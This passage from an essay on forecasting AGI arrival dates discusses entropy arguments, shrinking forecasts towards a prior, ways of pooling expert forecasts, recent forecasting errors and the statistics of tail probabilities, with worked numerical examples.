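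1. Someone who expects AGI early puts more probability on each year in which it might arrive than the report does.
2. A distribution that concentrates its probability in this way has lower entropy, which is a measure of spread.
3. Lower entropy means greater confidence.
4. Anyone who might be wrong should be less confident, and should therefore move towards the distribution with the highest entropy.
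5. Over future dates, higher entropy means spreading probability further ahead, so the median moves later.

This reasoning sets no limit on how wide the distribution should be. Yudkowsky asks Humbali about a median 50,000 years away. Someone might choose that median because our species has gone at least 50,000 years without building AGI and, by the logic of Gott's formula, should expect to wait about as long again. That distribution has far more entropy than the report's, so Humbali should prefer it. But it also implies about 99% confidence that AGI will not arrive in the next 1,000 years, and Humbali admits that he would call anyone who said so overconfident.

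He then falls back on a median of 30 years as the most uncertain view a person can hold, because spreading the probability further would mean saying that AGI probably won't arrive within 30 years, and concentrating it would mean saying that it probably will. But the same argument works for 10 years or 300, so it gives no reason to choose 30. Yudkowsky suspects that people choose 30 because it sounds reasonable. He cites a rule he credits to Charles Platt, that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away. Commenters checked the rule against a collection of past predictions, and one found a median of roughly 35 years for predictions made since 1994.

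### Entropy depends on how one divides time

To calculate entropy, a forecaster divides the future into bins and gives each bin i a probability p<sub>i</sub>. The entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub>.

Entropy is zero if one bin has all the probability, and highest if every bin has the same amount. The distribution with the highest entropy therefore depends on the choice of bins. Humbali assumes one-year bins, but a commenter called Gurkenglas asked why the bins should not be 2023–2024, 2025–2099, 2100–3000 and everything later. Entropy over those four bins is highest when they are equally likely, so 2023–2024 gets a quarter of the probability.

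The table compares four distributions. The last column uses five bins: the first year, years 2–10, years 11–100, years 101–1,000 and years 1,001–10,000.

| Distribution | Median wait | Entropy with one-year bins | Entropy with the five bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even over 10 years | 5 years | 3.3 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Even over 100 years | 50 years | 6.6 bits | 0.52 bits |
| Even over 10,000 years | 5,000 years | 13.3 bits | 0.52 bits |
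| 20% in each of the five bins | 55 years | 8.8 bits | 2.32 bits |

The even spread over 10,000 years appears the most uncertain of the four with one-year bins, but with the five bins it has hardly more entropy than an even spread over ten years, because 90% of its probability falls in the last bin. Rafael Harth, another commenter, called a distribution of this kind ludicrously confident. Someone who holds it is 99% sure that AGI will not arrive this century or in the first quarter of the next.

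Even with one-year bins, higher entropy does not require a later median. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that one can move probability from the report's peak around 2050 to earlier years. Suppose a forecaster puts 10% on 2027–2046, 80% on 2047–2056 and 10% on 2057–2076, spread evenly within each period. Her median is the end of 2051 and the entropy is 4.4 bits. If she moves 40 percentage points from the middle period to the first, the entropy rises to 5.3 bits and the median moves five years earlier, to the end of 2046.

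Humbali's picture does describe one natural way of spreading probability, which a commenter called davidad compared to the diffusion of heat. If probability diffuses outwards but cannot flow into the past, the distribution and its median drift into the future without limit. But he added that entropy can also grow forever while the median stays at 2050, provided that only the half of the probability after 2050 spreads out.

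### Moving back towards a prior

A better account of doubt starts from what the forecaster would believe without the model she doubts. Suppose her model gives AGI a 60% chance by the end of 2036, and she sees a 30% chance that the model is worthless. Without it, she would use the repaired Laplace rule, which gives 12.5%. Her overall forecast is then

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 12.5% = 46%.

Doubt has moved the AGI forecast later, as Humbali wanted. But a sceptic whose model gives a 1% chance of AGI by 2036, and who doubts that model just as much, should move to 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 12.5%, or about 4.5%, which is more than four times as high. The direction of the change depends on whether the fallback probability is above or below the model's, not on entropy.

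The fallback should also keep whatever the forecaster knows independently of the model. Doubting a calculation about computing power gives her no reason to ignore the AI results of 2026. With those results, Davidson's central prior for AGI by 2036 rose to about 50%. Falling back on that figure instead would leave the first forecaster at 57% and take the sceptic to nearly 16%.

The commenter So8res distinguished several ways a forecaster can be wrong. She may have misread an observation, in which case she should undo the update it caused. She may have misjudged how likely the evidence was under some hypothesis, in which case she should ask whether she tends to err in one direction. Most often, So8res thought, she has left out the right hypothesis, though she may be able to say something about it even if she can't name it.

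Yudkowsky uses this kind of argument against the report. Researchers keep finding ways to build AI with less computing power, so a method nobody has thought of yet will probably need less than the best method known today. Unknown methods therefore favour earlier dates. The character who speaks for Open Philanthropy replies that Yudkowsky cannot call the report's calculation uninformative and also say that its dates are predictably too late. Yudkowsky concedes that this objection has some merit, and restates his view as two separate claims. Unknown obstacles, however, favour later dates, and Lifland moved his own forecast later partly to allow for unknown mistakes. A forecaster has to weigh more efficient methods against obstacles, and cannot tell from general uncertainty alone which will have the larger effect.

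A wide range around a number does not help if the number is the wrong thing to measure. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second, and projected when computers would match it. He wrote that even a thousandfold error would move the date by only 20 years, because computers were improving quickly. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* gives his prediction for strong AI as about 2010, although one commenter reads his book as predicting human-level machines by 2028. Supercomputers had passed 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second by 2002, but strong AI did not follow. Moravec's 20-year margin allowed for a mistake about the brain's computing power, but not for the possibility that people would have that much computing power and still not know how to build strong AI with it.

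### Counting the same doubt twice

Harth and Adele Lopez objected that a probability distribution already expresses uncertainty. If the forecaster included a 30% chance of model failure when she arrived at 46%, the question "what if you're wrong?" gives her no new reason to change it. Another commenter, CronoDAS, noted that someone could ask the same question about the revised forecast, and then about the next. If she cut the model's weight by 30% each time, only 17% of it would remain after five rounds, and she would end up at the fallback without having learned anything.

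This objection is sound for a forecaster who really has allowed for her mistakes, but most people have not. Earlier sections described 80% intervals that contained the true value between 39% and 57% of the time. A forecaster who knows this and has no record of doing better should widen her range, and the experiments give her no reason to widen it only at the late end.

Experience can justify shifting a forecast in one direction. Yudkowsky says he moves his dates slightly later because events have tended to take longer than he expected. This resembles what Humbali asked for, but it corrects for a specific bias he has observed in himself. He refuses to move towards 2050 itself, because he thinks the reasoning behind that date is wrong.

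### Ord's case for breadth

In 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord argued for a wide distribution without relying on entropy. He argued that well-informed people disagree too much about AI for anyone to justify a narrow range of dates. These people come from different fields and bring evidence that no single person can judge. A forecaster who holds a narrow range must think her equals are very unlikely to see the matter more clearly than she does, but among equals that should happen about half the time.

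Ord's second point is that the experts themselves have broad distributions, which the public debate between "short" and "long" timelines obscures. His example is Kokotajlo, one of the best-known forecasters of early dates. Kokotajlo's curve for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028, but only 27% of the probability fell by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord also divided the probability by American presidential term: 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% in all later terms. Kokotajlo has since moved towards earlier dates, so the curve is a better guide to how broad his beliefs were than to what he thinks now.

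Ord's own forecast is for transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, or roughly 2029 to 2126. In an interview in August 2026, he told Wiblin that he could not rule out arrival within nine months, though he thought it less likely. If the 10% before his interval is spread evenly over the three years, the probability of arrival is 2.5% within nine months and about 1 in 16 million within the next minute. The 10% after the interval covers everything from 2127 to "never", so his probability of arrival after 3000 can be anything up to 10%.

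Disagreement among experts widens a combined forecast considerably. The three forecasters from 2023 gave medians of 4, 13 and 40 years for the automation of remote jobs, and Ord thought one could do a lot worse than a mixture of their views. Suppose, for illustration, that each forecast is a log-normal distribution whose 80% interval extends a factor of five on either side of the median, a factor of 25 in total. Averaging the three probabilities for every date then gives a median of about 13 years and an 80% interval from 1.7 to 98 years, a factor of nearly 60, with the extra width on both sides of the median.

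Averaging dates instead of probabilities would have hidden the three people's disagreement. If the forecaster takes the geometric mean of their 10th percentiles, and does the same for their medians and 90th percentiles, the interval runs from about 2.5 to 64 years. This is a factor of 25 again, so their disagreement has not widened the interval.

Whether Ord's argument succeeds depends on who counts as an equal. Yudkowsky does not regard most of those who disagree with him as equals, and he asks why one group's opinions should influence his forecast when he could defer to many others. He also thinks people should not be criticised merely for having narrower distributions, because some of them may know more. His test is whether they can predict the near future, since someone who knows enough to place AGI within a few years of a particular date should also be able to make a bold and correct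 prediction about the time before it arrives. This test is fair, and it applies to his own forecasts too. Someone who passes it deserves more than equal weight in a mixture, but few people have a record long enough to justify ignoring everyone else.

### Belief and plan

Ord's distribution gave transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in the next five years, so a project, such as a book, that needs five years to produce results keeps about 80% of its expected value. He thinks such projects are undervalued by people who work on AI risk.

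In a reply, Greenblatt agreed with many of Ord's points, including the breadth of the distribution, but thought most people should still plan for AGI to arrive soon. He gave about a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He also argued that early arrival is riskier and easier to prepare for, because less will have changed by then, and that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AGI comes late, while the reverse is less often true.

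Two people can disagree about plans while holding almost the same beliefs. Suppose the chance of AGI within five years is 20%. One project is worth 30 units if AGI arrives by then and 2 if it does not, so its expected value is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 2, or 7.6. Another is worth nothing if AGI arrives by then and 8 if it does not, so its expected value is 6.4. A person who chooses the first project is preparing for the less likely outcome, and she can do so without raising her estimate above 20%. If she raises it to match her plan, she will misjudge her next choice, where the payoffs may differ.

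### Combining forecasts that disagree about the tails

In October 2025 a forum user put the probability of AGI by 2032 below 0.1%, while one of his critics would have accepted "below 20%". If we treat 0.1% and 20% as their forecasts and give both people equal weight, the average is about 10%. The geometric mean of the odds, found as before by multiplying them and taking the square root, gives a probability of 1.6%. The two methods differ by a factor of about six.

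| Forecasts | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 20% | 35% | 33% |
| 0.1% and 20% | 10% | 1.6% |
| 5 × 10<sup>−30</sup>, 1.3 × 10<sup>−4</sup> and 1% | 0.34% | 2 × 10<sup>−12</sup> |

The last row uses the probabilities of arrival after 3000 from the exponential, log-normal and Lomax curves with a median of 10 years. The method of combining forecasts barely matters in the middle of a distribution, but in the tails it can matter more than the forecasts themselves. An average can never fall below the highest forecast divided by the number of forecasters, so the person with the fattest tail dominates it. The geometric mean gives the most influence to whoever gave the smallest probability.

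Averaging the probabilities is right when the forecasters hold incompatible views and one of them is correct. If either the author or the critic understands AI, and each is equally likely to be right, the chance of AGI by 2032 is the average of 0.1% and 20%, or about 10%. The geometric mean suits forecasters who share a general view but make separate errors in judging the same evidence, as long as those errors are equally likely to raise or lower the odds by a given factor.

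The two methods also handle new evidence differently. Suppose a new result is ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2032 as if it doesn't. The author's forecast rises from 0.1% to 1% and the critic's from 20% to 71%. The geometric mean of the new odds gives 14%, the same as combining the forecasts first and then updating. Averaging the new forecasts gives 36%, but updating the old average gives 53%. These differ because the result is also evidence about who was right. The critic had thought such a result much more likely than the author had, so the critic's weight in the average should rise from 50% to about 74%, which brings the average of the new forecasts to 53% as well.

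For remote dates, averaging the forecasters' probabilities is usually safer than taking their geometric mean. The geometric mean gives a figure such as 5 × 10<sup>−30</sup> the weight of an extremely well-informed opinion, even though it only reflects the choice of curve. The geometric mean is reasonable only if every forecaster chose her tail deliberately. Anyone who averages should check that the fattest tail isn't a careless guess.

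Neither method makes full use of independent evidence. Suppose two people start from the repaired Laplace rule's 12.5% chance of AGI by 2036, or odds of 1 to 7, and each has independent evidence that triples those odds. Each person's forecast rises to odds of 3 to 7, or 30%, and both methods leave the combined forecast there. Someone who had both pieces of evidence would reach odds of 9 to 7, or 56%. AI forecasters mostly read the same papers and try the same models, so their evidence overlaps and the right combined forecast would usually be closer to 30%.

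They also read one another's forecasts. Greenblatt usually states probabilities close to what he would believe without deferring to anyone, because otherwise people who defer to him could be deferring partly to their own opinions. His forecast after deferring is somewhat wider and has a later median. If ten people each adjust towards the group before publishing, their forecasts will be close together, and a reader may mistake the agreement for ten separate reasons to be confident.

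### What recent forecasts got wrong

Past forecasts can help decide both the centre and the width of the distribution. The remedy is to shift it if forecasts miss in the same direction, and to widen it if they miss in both directions.

Todd found that most of the errors in forecasts for the 18 months to October 2026 were underestimates of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most, but AI experts did too. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the figure was already $100 billion in July. His own errors were also large. He had predicted that the best score on the mathematics test FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

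At least one careful forecast erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, described AI going from the full automation of coding to superintelligence within 2027. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025, they found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Taking the mean of the individual predictions instead gave 75%, and taking the median gave 84%. In July 2026, with more data, they put the overall pace at about 75%.

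Together these results suggest that the centre of a typical expert's forecast should be earlier, though not as early as in *AI 2027*. They are less informative about how wide the forecast should be. They cover only eighteen months, and a single cause, such as faster progress in training models to reason, could have made hundreds of forecasts wrong at once. A forecaster also can't assume that reaching a benchmark score years early brings AGI forward by the same number of years, because developers work hard on whatever the benchmarks measure.

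### The gap between tasks and occupations

The largest survey of AI researchers shows how much a forecast can depend on wording. In this 2023 survey, which Adamczewski analysed, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

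An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks. Yet researchers put the median for occupations 69 years later. Different people answered the two questions, so the inconsistency is in the group's combined answers, not in any one person's. Perhaps "occupation" made people picture a whole job with all its complications, while "task" made them think of something that fits in a benchmark.

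The survey told respondents to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The 69-year gap between the medians therefore can't reflect slow employers, wars or bans. A similar survey a year earlier had given medians of 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, so the two dates moved 13 and 48 years earlier within a year. These answers are too old to tell us much about what researchers believe at the end of 2026, but they show that a change of wording can move a group's median by 69 years. The range around either median would not reveal this. The 10% points were only ten years apart, so the wording affected the late half of the distribution far more than the early end.

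### Why the record says little about the tails

Suppose the invented forecaster from the first section decides from the recent record that she has been expecting everything to take 50% too long, so she divides every wait in her table by 1.5. Her median moves from the end of 2040, 14 years away, to the spring of 2036. Her probability of arrival after 3000 was 2%. It now equals the probability she used to give to arrival after 3487, because a wait of 1,461 years has become one of 974. If she had spread the 2% over many thousands of years, it hardly changes. Any part of her tail that represented "never" would not change at all, because an infinite wait divided by 1.5 is still infinite.

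Testing the tails directly would take a great many forecasts. Suppose forecasters each leave 1% of the probability beyond some late date for each of n inventions. If the true chance that an invention arrives after its date is p, and the cases are independent, the chance that none of them arrives late is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If none of the n inventions arrives late, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3/n.

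Supporting a 1% tail therefore takes about 300 comparable forecasts without a miss. A 0.1% tail takes 3,000, and the repaired Laplace rule's probability of 1 in 37 million for the next minute would take about 110 million forecasts. Twenty forecasts without a miss would be a respectable record for one person, but they are still consistent with a true miss rate of 14%. Laplace's original rule is less demanding, but it still takes 98 forecasts without a miss to bring the estimated chance of a miss down to 1%, and nobody has that many resolved forecasts about technologies that resemble AGI.

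The cases would also have to be independent, and AI milestones are not. If every pair of n results has a correlation of ρ, the results carry about as much information as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 300 forecasts are equivalent to about ten independent ones, and ten forecasts without a miss are compatible with a true miss rate of 26%.

Late tails are also hard to check because the first forecasts to resolve are those whose events came early. For example, 300 forecasts made in 2025 might each give a 1% chance that their event arrives after 2100. If 60 of the events have happened by the end of 2026, those 60 forecasts all count as successes for the 1% tail. None of them could have counted as a failure by then, because no event can arrive after 2100 until 2100 has passed.
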